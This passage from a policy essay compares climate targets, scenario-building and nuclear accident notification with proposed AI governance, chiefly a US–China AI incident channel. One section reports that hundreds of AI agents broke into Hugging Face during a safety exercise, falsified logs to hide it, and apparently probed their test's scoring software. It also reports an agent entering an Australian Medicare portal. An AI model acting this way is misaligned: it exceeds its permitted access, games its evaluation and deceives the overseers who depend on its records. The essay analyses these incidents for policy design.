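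The history of the 2°C goal supports CFG on one point, because politicians can settle on a number before the science is complete. But people had been measuring temperature for centuries, so a government that disliked 2°C could ask for 1.5°C and everybody knew what it meant. Negotiators who wanted AI to be "half as risky" would have no comparable scale for measuring the risk.

### What could stand in for temperature

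Temperature suits an international goal because independent groups measure it and get similar results, it responds to emissions in a known proportion, and it rises before the worst damage arrives. It also summarises in one figure many harms that warming causes, from failed harvests to rising seas. The harms from AI have no such common cause. A model that makes pathogens easier to build and one that evades human control are dangerous for different reasons, and a company may concentrate power using a model that does neither.

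Stand-ins are available at three points between cause and harm:

| Point | In climate policy | In AI policy | Weakness of the AI measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Tonnes of CO2 | Training compute | Better algorithms get more capability from the same amount |
| Condition | Temperature | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | Tests go out of date, and developers control access to models |
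| Harm | Lost lives, harvests and reefs | AI incidents | The count may stay low until a catastrophe |

Capability tests are the best candidate because, of the measures available while there is still time to act, they are the most closely tied to the danger. Their scores should be kept separate, since an average across biology, self-copying and self-improvement could fall while one of the three rose to a dangerous level. Training compute can show which models to test first, and incidents can reveal dangers that the tests missed. States would then negotiate several numbers instead of one, without a ratio for converting any of them into harm.

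States would also have to set limits on AI more cautiously than they did for the climate. Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, says that 1.5°C "must now be approached from above", Argus Media reports, meaning that temperatures will pass the limit and then have to be brought back down. This is possible in principle because people can remove carbon from the air, although some losses will be permanent. States may be unable to withdraw a dangerous AI capability once a model's weights have been copied around the world, so they would need to set the limit well below the level at which the harm begins.

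## Warning other states of an accident: the 1986 nuclear convention and the US–China AI channel

Unlike global temperature, which rises slowly enough for everyone to see a limit coming, an AI system can exceed its limits overnight. Other countries then need to hear about it quickly. States accepted a duty to warn each other of nuclear accidents in 1986, after the Soviet Union had kept quiet about the Chernobyl accident.

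### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1.23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. The authorities began evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat the following afternoon, but they told no other government. On Monday morning a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 km away. Staff first suspected a leak at their own plant. Swedish experts used wind data to trace the radioactive material to the Soviet Union, where officials at first denied knowing of any accident. Soviet television read out a statement of a few sentences shortly after 9 p.m. Moscow time, nearly 68 hours after the explosion.

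Other governments had lost time in which they could have warned parents not to give children fresh milk, the main route by which radioactive iodine reaches the thyroid. Negotiators met in Vienna that summer, and states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, five months after the explosion. It took effect a month later. Its objective, stated in the preamble, is to minimise the consequences of radiation that crosses borders.

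The duty applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention sets no threshold for dose, quantity of radiation or distance from the border, and its only deadline for notification is "forthwith". The state where the accident happened decides whether it is significant enough to report. If it is, that state must tell the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. It must then follow up with the likely cause, the weather, radiation measurements and any protective steps it has taken.

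The 1986 convention sets no numerical threshold for warning other states, whereas IAEA inspectors work to figures such as 8 kg of plutonium and a detection time in months. A threshold would have been awkward to use, because the operators of a burning reactor rarely know how much has escaped. Because the convention uses the words "may" and "could", a government has to give warning before it is sure.

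The 1986 convention leaves a state room not to report an accident. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the air, and no state reported an accident. Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded in 2019 that it had most likely come from the Mayak nuclear complex in the southern Urals, which Russia denied. The concentrations over Europe were too low to harm anyone, so even if the ruthenium did come from Mayak, Russia could argue that the release had no safety significance for another state and that it had no duty to report it.

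The convention's duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons. It lets states report them voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers have declared that they will. An AI agreement would probably need a similar compromise for military systems.

### Contact points, a scale and rehearsals

A warning is of little use if nobody receives it, so the convention requires each party to name a contact point and the IAEA to keep one of its own available around the clock. States can now post notifications on a secure IAEA website, where all the other contact points can see them.

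In 1990 the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, whose members are mostly rich countries, introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979 was a level 5 accident, and only Chernobyl and Fukushima have reached level 7.

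The scale helps officials explain an event to the public, and its designers did not intend it to trigger a warning or an emergency response. Using it that way would be a mistake because the final rating can come late. The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011, and Japanese regulators rated it at level 5 a week later and at level 7 only on 12 April. A neighbour that waited for the final rating would have waited a month before acting.

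The IAEA also rehearses the system in exercises called ConvEx. The simplest kind checks whether contact points receive a message and reply. The largest, ConvEx-3, takes place every three to five years and simulates a whole emergency. In the most recent, on 24 and 25 June 2025, more than 75 countries spent about 36 hours responding to an imagined accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant. Neighbouring Bulgaria and Moldova practised matching their protective measures to Romania's, and the organisers added cybersecurity problems and simulated social media. Matching measures is worth practising because governments have contradicted each other in real emergencies. In 2011, Japan evacuated people within 20 km of the Fukushima plant, while the United States advised its citizens to stay 80 km away.

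### A warning to an adversary

The Moscow–Washington hotline had a different purpose, which was to let the American and Soviet leaders exchange messages quickly in a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, their messages had taken hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. They used teleprinters because written messages are harder to misunderstand than a telephone call through interpreters. Operators tested the line every hour. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship.

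Johnson's message was meant to stop Soviet commanders from misreading what they saw on their radar, not to protect anyone from the original attack. In 1971 the US and Soviet governments promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Covering unexplained incidents is useful because it requires a government to report an incident before it has worked out what happened.

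A channel for AI incidents could let people protect themselves, as a warning under the 1986 convention does, or let a rival refrain from attacking, as a message on the hotline does. The two uses need different triggers and different people to send and receive the messages.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out controls on chip exports. The Chinese commerce ministry said the same round of trade consultations also included the two countries' first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

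The leaders endorsed both ideas in Washington later that week, and each government published its own account. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
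| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | A bilateral channel "for SI incidents" | A bilateral channel "for AI incidents" |

*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not use it. For now the difference is only one of wording, since President Trump uses the term to mean AI in general. It could cause trouble in a formal agreement, because no incident so far has involved superintelligence in the usual sense.

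Neither text defines an incident, names an official to contact or sets a deadline. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash, and "who sits at each end". The 1986 convention also set no numerical threshold for significance, but it specified what a notification must contain and who must be reachable.

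Bessent described his plans in more detail in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned a direct channel for the countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Preventing misunderstanding is the closest either government has come to stating an objective, and it is the purpose of the hotline rather than of the 1986 convention.

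### Shenzhen, and whether the channel works

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The Chinese account included a pledge to cooperate more on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump told Fox News afterwards that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on reasonable rules. The Chinese embassy in Washington said the two countries should ensure that AI is "always under human control", according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*.

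The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is broader than the 2024 understanding, in which President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because nobody has written down whether a commander who approves a list of a thousand targets drawn up by a machine is involved enough.

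None of this shows that the channel exists in practice. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, noted that Bessent did not say in his 10 November speech whether it was operational. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the two sides had confirmed a second round of the dialogue for 27 November, but no account of its results seems to have been published. In December the South China Morning Post said the status of both the dialogue and the channel remained unclear. According to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, it added that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

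The dialogue is also part of the two countries' trade consultations, with a finance official and a vice-premier in charge. That gives it access to both leaders and a regular timetable. But the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips the week of the summit. If the trade talks broke down, the AI channel could stop too, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

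The US and Chinese defence ministries set up a telephone link in 2008, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He still thinks talking could help each government understand the risks.

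### What should set off a warning?

Specialists disagree about which events a government should have to report. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Reporting only serious harm would keep trivial messages out of the channel, and neither government could easily deny that a closed hospital matters. But the warning would arrive after the damage, and officials may need weeks to establish that an AI system caused it.

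Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger for a warning is an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the US or China. Warnings about unauthorised access would come earlier than warnings about damage, because an intruder is usually inside a system for some time before anything breaks. There would also be far more of them, many about harmless events.

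Unauthorised access poses a deeper difficulty, because the United States and China routinely spy on each other's computers and neither will use the channel to report its own spies. The trigger would therefore have to cover only AI agents that act outside their operators' instructions. A government that discovers an intrusion would then hear from its rival that the intruder was a runaway program from a private laboratory. This might be true, but an intelligence service behind the intrusion would also want the victim to believe it. The Straits Times reports that Christopher LaRoche wrote about this problem in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He said it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country.

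A third candidate is any incident that threatens national security, which is how *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the American proposal. Like the 1986 wording, it leaves the judgement to officials. It is weaker in one respect, because each government could read it as referring to its own security, whereas the convention's test is significance for another state.

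Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should quickly hear about any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Her distinction helps decide who should speak to whom, because engineers can sort out a research accident but have no authority to tell another country that an incident at one of its hospitals is not an attack.

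Liu Chong, of a Chinese state think tank, proposes response levels in place of a fixed red line. The parties would agree in advance what each kind of event requires of them, and a minor event would require only a message. A government could then warn its rival without admitting that it had crossed a red line. If every warning required that admission, the government would have reason to wait and hope that nobody noticed.

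### Two incidents from 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents show that whether an incident would call for a warning depends heavily on how the triggers are worded. Neither involved China, so they can be used to test the triggers but not the US–China channel itself.

The first is the intrusion into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents took part during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions. METR investigated and found in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the software that scored their test worked.

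The second began earlier but attracted less notice at first. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government received a report of it 84 days later, on 10 September.

| Trigger | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Serious physical or economic harm | Doubtful | Doubtful, unless the access exposed sensitive data |
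| Unauthorised access by an AI agent in the US or China | Yes | No, because the portal is in Australia |
| The same trigger extended to every country | Yes | Yes |
| Threat to national security | Arguable | Arguable |
| Possible significance for another state, as in 1986 | Probably, since developers in many countries use the platform | Yes |

The harm trigger performs worst because it might have missed both events, even though they persuaded many governments to take the subject seriously. The unauthorised-access trigger covers both, provided that it applies everywhere. The 1986 wording also does well, and it covers the Medicare case most clearly because a company in one country had let a system loose in another country's government computers.

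The Medicare case also shows the limits of a channel between two governments. Australia is an American ally and was very unlikely to mistake the intrusion for an act of war. It needed a warning that would let it check its systems and fix the vulnerability, which a US–China channel could not have provided. Shared reporting among many countries, which the leaders called for in September 2026, would suit this case better.

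### When the clock starts

Eighty-four days is about 30 times as long as the Soviet silence over Chernobyl. The comparison is partly unfair, because the portal incident did not require anyone to shelter indoors, and it is unclear how much of that time passed before OpenAI understood what its agent had done. But part of the difference is that radiation is easier to detect than a computer intrusion. The Soviet Union spoke on the third day because its accident had already set off an alarm in Sweden. Any well-equipped laboratory can detect radiation that crosses a border, so governments know that they are unlikely to hide a large release for long. A computer intrusion may leave no trace that the victim recognises, and the agents at Hugging Face falsified some of the traces they did leave.

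Suppose the United States had promised in January to tell other countries about such intrusions within one day. If that day were counted from the access itself, the deadline for the Medicare portal would have been 19 June. If it were counted from when the US government learned of the access, and the company had told Washington only in September, Australia would have known nothing for 84 days without the United States breaking its promise. To be useful, a duty to notify would have to bind the company as well.

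Triolo also argues that both governments need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they can agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The 1986 negotiators could assume domestic oversight was in place, because every state with a reactor already licensed and supervised it. China has no comprehensive AI law yet. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, has called for mandatory incident reporting and for the two countries to align their definitions of AI accidents, according to Free Press Journal.

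The Hugging Face case raises a different problem of timing. Between 16 and 20 July, the world knew about a serious attack but not that AI agents from an American laboratory were behind it. If the target had been a Chinese platform, a rule requiring a warning only when an AI system is responsible would not have applied until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, and Beijing would have spent the most dangerous days guessing. The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow deals with this by covering unexplained incidents. Under a similar rule, an American official could have called Beijing on the first day to say that the government had not ordered the attack and was looking for the source, and called again when OpenAI found it.

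### How response levels might work

Liu Chong's idea fits both cases better than a single trigger, if the levels depend on facts that officials can know in the first hours. The following levels are an illustration and not his own:

| Level | What officials know | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent broke into a system in its developer's own country | Include it in a monthly summary |
| 2 | An agent broke into a system in another country | Tell that country within a day |
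| 3 | The intrusion is continuing, or the target could take it for an attack by a state | Call within an hour and keep the line open |
| 4 | It affects nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure | Put the leaders in touch at once |

The Medicare access would be at level 2. The attack on Hugging Face, an American company, would start at level 1, which looks too low given that hundreds of agents took part. The company's foreign users could justify level 2, but the drafters would have to decide whether to count them. If the platform had been Chinese, the attack would have started at level 3.

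The country responsible for an event has a reason to rate it low. The Fukushima ratings rose for a month even though Japan was not trying to hide the accident. The table therefore sets the level by where the intruder is and what it has reached, and leaves the final damage to be assessed later. The victim should also be able to raise the level. If Chinese officials believe they are under attack, the event is at level 3, even if an American laboratory rates it lower.

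Reassuring the other state at level 3 would require evidence, and the best evidence is also the most sensitive. Logs could show that an agent was running inside a company's test without orders from the state, but they could also reveal what the model can do and how the company trains it. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well the two sides protect such information. A government could let a few officials from the other side read the logs on its own premises, as states can already do when IAEA inspectors need to see sensitive designs. This would take days to arrange, so it could only help confirm an explanation already given.

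The agents' falsified logs add to the problem, because if a company cannot trust its own records, its government cannot offer them as proof. Companies could keep a second set of records that agents cannot change, and officials would need to ask for this before an incident.

### An exercise for the channel

Nuclear officials use the ConvEx exercises to practise during the years between real emergencies, but the AI channel has no equivalent. The two governments may find it hard to agree on a scenario, since each would reveal something about its fears. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start a war, escalate a conflict or prolong one. He said this work should be done before such errors cause terrible harm.

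The two governments could begin by copying the simplest of the nuclear drills, sending a test message in the middle of the night to see whether anybody replies. A first scenario exercise could then use the Hugging Face attack with a Chinese platform as the target. Players in Beijing would see hundreds of intruders and damaged logs, while players in Washington would know only that an American company had not yet accounted for all its agents. The organisers could see who calls first, what they are allowed to say and whether the other side believes them.

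## Climate scenarios: how scientists and governments settle on a common set

Two governments have to agree on what happens in an AI emergency before they can rehearse it together, but there is no set of AI scenarios that most governments accept as a starting point. Climate researchers have worked from common sets since the early 1990s. A reader can compare a study of wheat in India with a study of floods in Germany because both teams took their projected temperatures from the same few scenarios.

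### Who builds, who assesses and who approves

Researchers build the scenarios. Some teams use integrated assessment models, which simulate energy, land use and the economy together, to turn a description of the future into yearly emissions. Climate modellers then calculate the resulting temperature and rainfall, and other researchers estimate the effects on crops, coasts and health.

The IPCC relies on volunteer authors to assess published research and does no research of its own. Its 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors and cited more than 14,000 publications.

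In the last step, representatives of 195 states approve each summary for policymakers line by line. A full cycle of reports typically takes five to seven years (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*). The authors attend the approval session and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, but governments can still remove material. In Berlin in April 2014, they removed from one summary figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The figures stayed in the longer report, which far fewer ministers read. Critics have also accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise. The benefit of government approval is that a government will find it awkward to dispute a finding in later negotiations if it has already approved it.

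### From the 2000 scenarios to today's design

In 2000 the IPCC still produced the scenarios itself. Its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* contained 40, grouped into four storylines by whether the world became more global or more regional and whether people prioritized economic growth or the environment. None included policies adopted specifically to limit climate change.

These scenarios were slow to use because each group of researchers had to wait for the previous group to finish. In 2006 the IPCC decided to leave the next set to the research community, which changed the order of work. Researchers first chose four levels of radiative forcing, the extra energy that human activity causes the planet to retain, measured in watts per square metre. Climate modellers could then start on the four corresponding Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) while other researchers were still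 writing the social storylines.

There are five storylines, called Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). They differ in how hard it would be for people to cut emissions and to adapt to warming:

| Storyline | Cutting emissions | Adapting |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | Easier | Easier |
| SSP2, middle of the road | Moderate | Moderate |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | Harder | Harder |
| SSP4, inequality | Easier | Harder |
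| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | Harder | Easier |

A full scenario pairs a storyline with a level of forcing. In the label SSP2-4.5, "SSP2" is the middle-of-the-road storyline, in which population, income and technology roughly follow past trends. "4.5" is the forcing in 2100 compared with pre-industrial times, in watts per square metre. It is easy to mistake for a temperature. A common approximation relates forcing to the concentration C of carbon dioxide that would cause it on its own, in parts per million:

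forcing = 5.35 × ln(C ÷ 278).

The pre-industrial concentration was about 278 parts per million, so a forcing of 4.5 corresponds to about 645. The IPCC's best estimate of warming under SSP2-4.5 is 2.7°C for the last two decades of the century, with a very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5°C. The range is wide because climate models respond differently to the same forcing.

Pairing lets researchers hold the climate fixed and vary society. The same heatwave would kill more people in the poor, divided world of SSP3 than in SSP1, and a health ministry can see how much of the difference comes from poverty. But some pairs don't work, since modellers found no way to bring SSP3 down to a forcing of 2.6, and only SSP5 reached 8.5.

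### The set for the next assessment

The newest set appeared in April 2026. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. CMIP is the project through which the world's climate modelling groups run the same experiments. Those groups can afford the computing time for only a handful of scenarios, so the choice matters a good deal. The steering committee held a first meeting in June 2023, sent a draft to about 80 advisers from around the world late that year, and opened another to public review in May 2024. It settled on seven:

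| Scenario | What happens to emissions |
|---|---|
| High | They go as high as is plausible, because governments roll back climate policies |
| High-to-Low | They follow a similar path to High until the second half of the century, then fall rapidly to net zero CO2 by 2100 |
| Medium | They follow from current policies, frozen as of 2025 |
| Medium-to-Low | They follow Medium until 2040, then fall gradually to net zero CO2 by 2100 |
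| Low | They fall enough to make it likely that warming stays below 2°C, without a return to 1.5°C this century |
| Low-to-Negative | They fall later than in Very Low, and large removals then bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 |
| Very Low | They fall as fast as is plausible, so warming passes 1.5°C by as little as possible and returns to it by 2100 |

The scenario names now describe emissions and no longer include a storyline or a level of forcing. Most climate models will calculate CO2 concentrations from emissions, whereas in earlier rounds they were given the concentrations. This adds uncertainty that the old method left out about how much carbon forests and oceans will absorb as the world warms. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect warming of about 1.5 to almost 3.5°C in 2100, depending on the scenario. According to the *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* from WCRP, the research programme that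 runs CMIP, warming could still exceed 4°C if the climate proves more sensitive than expected.

All seven scenarios assume that climate change does no damage to the economy, which may surprise anyone who uses the High scenario for planning. Researchers who study impacts need to start from a world without climate damage so that they do not count the same losses twice. But the assumption is least realistic in the High scenario, where the damage would be greatest.

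The process is also slow. In the previous round, the scenarios' historical data ended in 2015 and the last climate runs came in 2020, by which time five of the projected years had already passed. Modellers began calculating emissions for the new scenarios in September 2024. These scenarios will feed into an IPCC report expected in 2028 or 2029, according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*.

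### Scenarios without probabilities

The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) deliberately did not rank its scenarios by likelihood. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that decision-makers need probabilities and will invent their own if experts do not supply them. Suppose a higher sea wall would cost a city 2 billion euros and would prevent 20 billion euros of damage if emissions follow the highest scenario, but none otherwise. Leaving aside interest and risk aversion, the wall is worth building if that scenario has more than a 10 per cent chance. A council that votes on the wall is therefore implicitly judging whether the chance is above or below 10 per cent.

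Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on choices people have yet to make. Publishing an estimate of the climate's sensitivity to CO2 does not change that sensitivity, but publishing a probability of high emissions might change policy and so make high emissions more or less likely.

Van Vuuren and colleagues again give no probabilities, because the existing methods for calculating them depend on subjective judgements that researchers don't widely share. But they include only "plausible" scenarios, meaning those with a non-negligible chance of occurring, and they expect readers to consider the extremes less likely than the middle. They leave more precise estimates to later research. The city would learn that its worst case is possible though relatively unlikely, but not whether the chance is above 10 per cent.

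### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Leaving out probabilities had its worst effects with RCP8.5, the highest of the four pathways. Its modellers assumed no climate policy, a large population, slow technical progress and heavy use of coal. The other three pathways came from scenarios in which governments limited emissions. Researchers who wanted to show what would happen without climate policy therefore had only RCP8.5, and many papers and news reports called it "business as usual". But it represented the high end of the no-policy scenarios published at the time, at around the 90th percentile. Impact researchers also used it because strong warming is easier to distinguish from ordinary variations in the weather.

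Critics first questioned the coal use assumed in high-emission scenarios such as RCP8.5. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that such scenarios relied on an implausible return to coal. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out in *Nature* that reaching a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre would generally take a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, more than some estimates of recoverable coal. They accepted RCP8.5 as an unlikely worst case to study but objected to presenting it as the expected result of no further climate policy.

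Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 the same year. They found that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 had come within 1 per cent of the pathway, and argued that it remained useful for planning to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on uncertain emissions from land use, and that fossil fuel emissions were already expected to fall below the pathway. Defenders also argued that if thawing soils and dying forests release more carbon than models project, greenhouse gas concentrations could climb towards those in RCP8.5 even if people emit less than it assumes.

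The critics have largely won the argument over emissions. The IPCC wrote in its 2021 report that the likelihood of such high emissions was "considered low", but the comment was in a chapter and most readers never saw it. Van Vuuren and colleagues now judge the old top scenario implausible, given the falling cost of renewable energy, the introduction of climate policy and recent emissions. The political scientist Roger Pielke, a long-standing critic, stresses that the new High scenario is for exploration and not a reference case. Harris, in *The Carbon Dioxide Removal implications of the new CMIP7 future emission scenarios*, rejects the further claim that earlier climate predictions were exaggerated.

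These two positions are compatible. A model run that shows how a forcing of 8.5 affects rainfall is still as sound as it was, but a study that presented the resulting losses as the expected result of current policy was misleading from the start, and renaming the top scenario won't correct it. It is less clear whether the pathway was always implausible or became so because governments acted and solar panels got cheaper. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's point about coal suggests that it was always doubtful, and cheap renewables have clearly made it more so.

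### The central banks' scenarios

Financial supervisors use a separate set of scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a voluntary group of 147 central banks and supervisors. These scenarios describe economic growth, energy prices and climate damage over several decades. In a climate stress test, a supervisor gives banks one of the scenarios and asks how much they would lose on their loans. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan among the users of earlier versions.

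The NGFS separates transition risk, such as a coal plant losing its value when carbon becomes expensive, from physical risk, such as heat reducing harvests. To estimate much of the physical risk, it needs a damage function, a formula that converts changes in climate into lost economic output. In November 2024 the network adopted a new one from a paper that Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz had published in *Nature* that April. The new function accounted for variations in temperature and rainfall as well as average warming, and included the effect a bad year could have on growth for some time afterwards.

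The change raised estimated losses at 3°C of warming by the end of the century from between 7 and 14 per cent of world output to about 30 per cent, according to Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*, which summarises another report. A bank that compared the two editions would have seen its estimated climate losses at least double because the NGFS had changed one source.

In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques of the paper. Solomon Hsiang and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on faulty economic data for one country, Uzbekistan. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 under very high emissions fell from 62 per cent of output to 23 per cent. The other critique found that the paper had understated its uncertainty. The paper used data from more than 1,600 regions, but neighbouring regions share much of the same weather and many of the same recessions, so they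 provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated regions would.

The NGFS warned users about the critiques and said that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". The original paper put the mid-century loss at 19 per cent of income, with a likely range of 11 to 29 per cent. Altiorem gives the corrected figure as 17 per cent, with a range of 6 to 31 per cent. The NGFS's description was fair for the central estimate, but the wider range matters for a stress test, which examines how bad losses could get.

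*Nature* retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. The authors told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, that they broadly agreed with the criticisms and planned to submit a new version. In a statement the same day, the NGFS (2025) told users to bear the retraction in mind. It promised an updated method in the next edition, due at the end of 2026, and said a new independent scientific committee would advise it. Pielke complained in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* that the network had in effect told users to carry on.

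The NGFS could identify exactly which numbers depended on the paper, because its modellers had kept the damage function separate from most of the other modelling. The short-term scenarios and nearly all the results on transition risk were unaffected. But anyone who needed long-term physical losses in 2026 had to use a withdrawn formula or go back to an older edition. According to ABN AMRO's *New NGFS scenarios*, the older edition also relied on a single study, Kalkuhl and Wenz (2020). Wenz also co-wrote the paper behind the withdrawn formula.

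In *Too Big to Fail*, Pielke quotes an analyst named Hopper, who asked why the NGFS had adopted one paper's results when economists did not agree. Hopper cited a test of 800 plausible damage functions whose results ranged from large gains to large losses. Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* makes the opposite complaint, that even the higher estimates were too low because the formula assumes smooth, gradual damage. The NGFS could have answered both objections more easily if it had used several damage functions and published the range of results. Banks might have complained about planning for a range, but a retraction would then have removed only one of several estimates.

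### Who could do this for AI?

Three bodies already do part of the work for AI, all of them much faster than the IPCC:

| Body | Who writes | What governments do | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Volunteer scientists | Approve summaries line by line | Every five to seven years |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | Appoint the members and discuss the findings | Yearly, with briefs in between |
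| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts under one chair | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Roughly yearly |
| OECD | Staff and outside experts | Belong to the organisation | One set so far, to 2030 |

Producing scenarios quickly matters more for AI than for the climate. Ho and colleagues estimated that training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, training a system to a given capability would take 1/243 as much compute at the end of a five-year cycle as at the start. If an AI scenario set took as long to produce as the IPCC's, the systems it described could be obsolete before any government approved the text.

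Of the three, only the OECD has published a scenario set. Its *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) describes futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates until AI matches or exceeds people in most cognitive work. The OECD considers all four plausible, so nobody can claim that it endorses one forecast. But the scenarios vary only the pace of progress, as the RCPs varied only forcing. The scenarios made with Canadian officials also vary whether people stay in control. An equivalent of the SSPs would pair each pace with different social conditions, such as whether a few companies hold the leading models or anyone can download them. Researchers studying jobs, biosecurity and cyberattacks could then start from the same assumptions, which would make their results comparable.

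A common set of AI scenarios would face the RCP8.5 problem too. A "progress continues" scenario sounds like business as usual, and without probabilities many readers will treat it as the expected case. The organisers could leave the scenarios without probabilities, as climate researchers do, and publish a separate survey of how likely experts think each one is. The survey would go out of date quickly, but they could repeat it every few months without rewriting the scenarios.

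The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley summit in 2023, when governments commissioned a review of the science on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio has chaired it throughout, and the second full edition came out in February 2026. Pouget and colleagues note that the British government alone set the rules for the first edition and gave the chair full editorial control. Government advisers could comment and record dissents, and Ireland's adviser recorded one, calling the tone too negative. The report could use only published sources, which is a serious limit because companies keep much of the best evidence private.

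### The UN panel and its first brief

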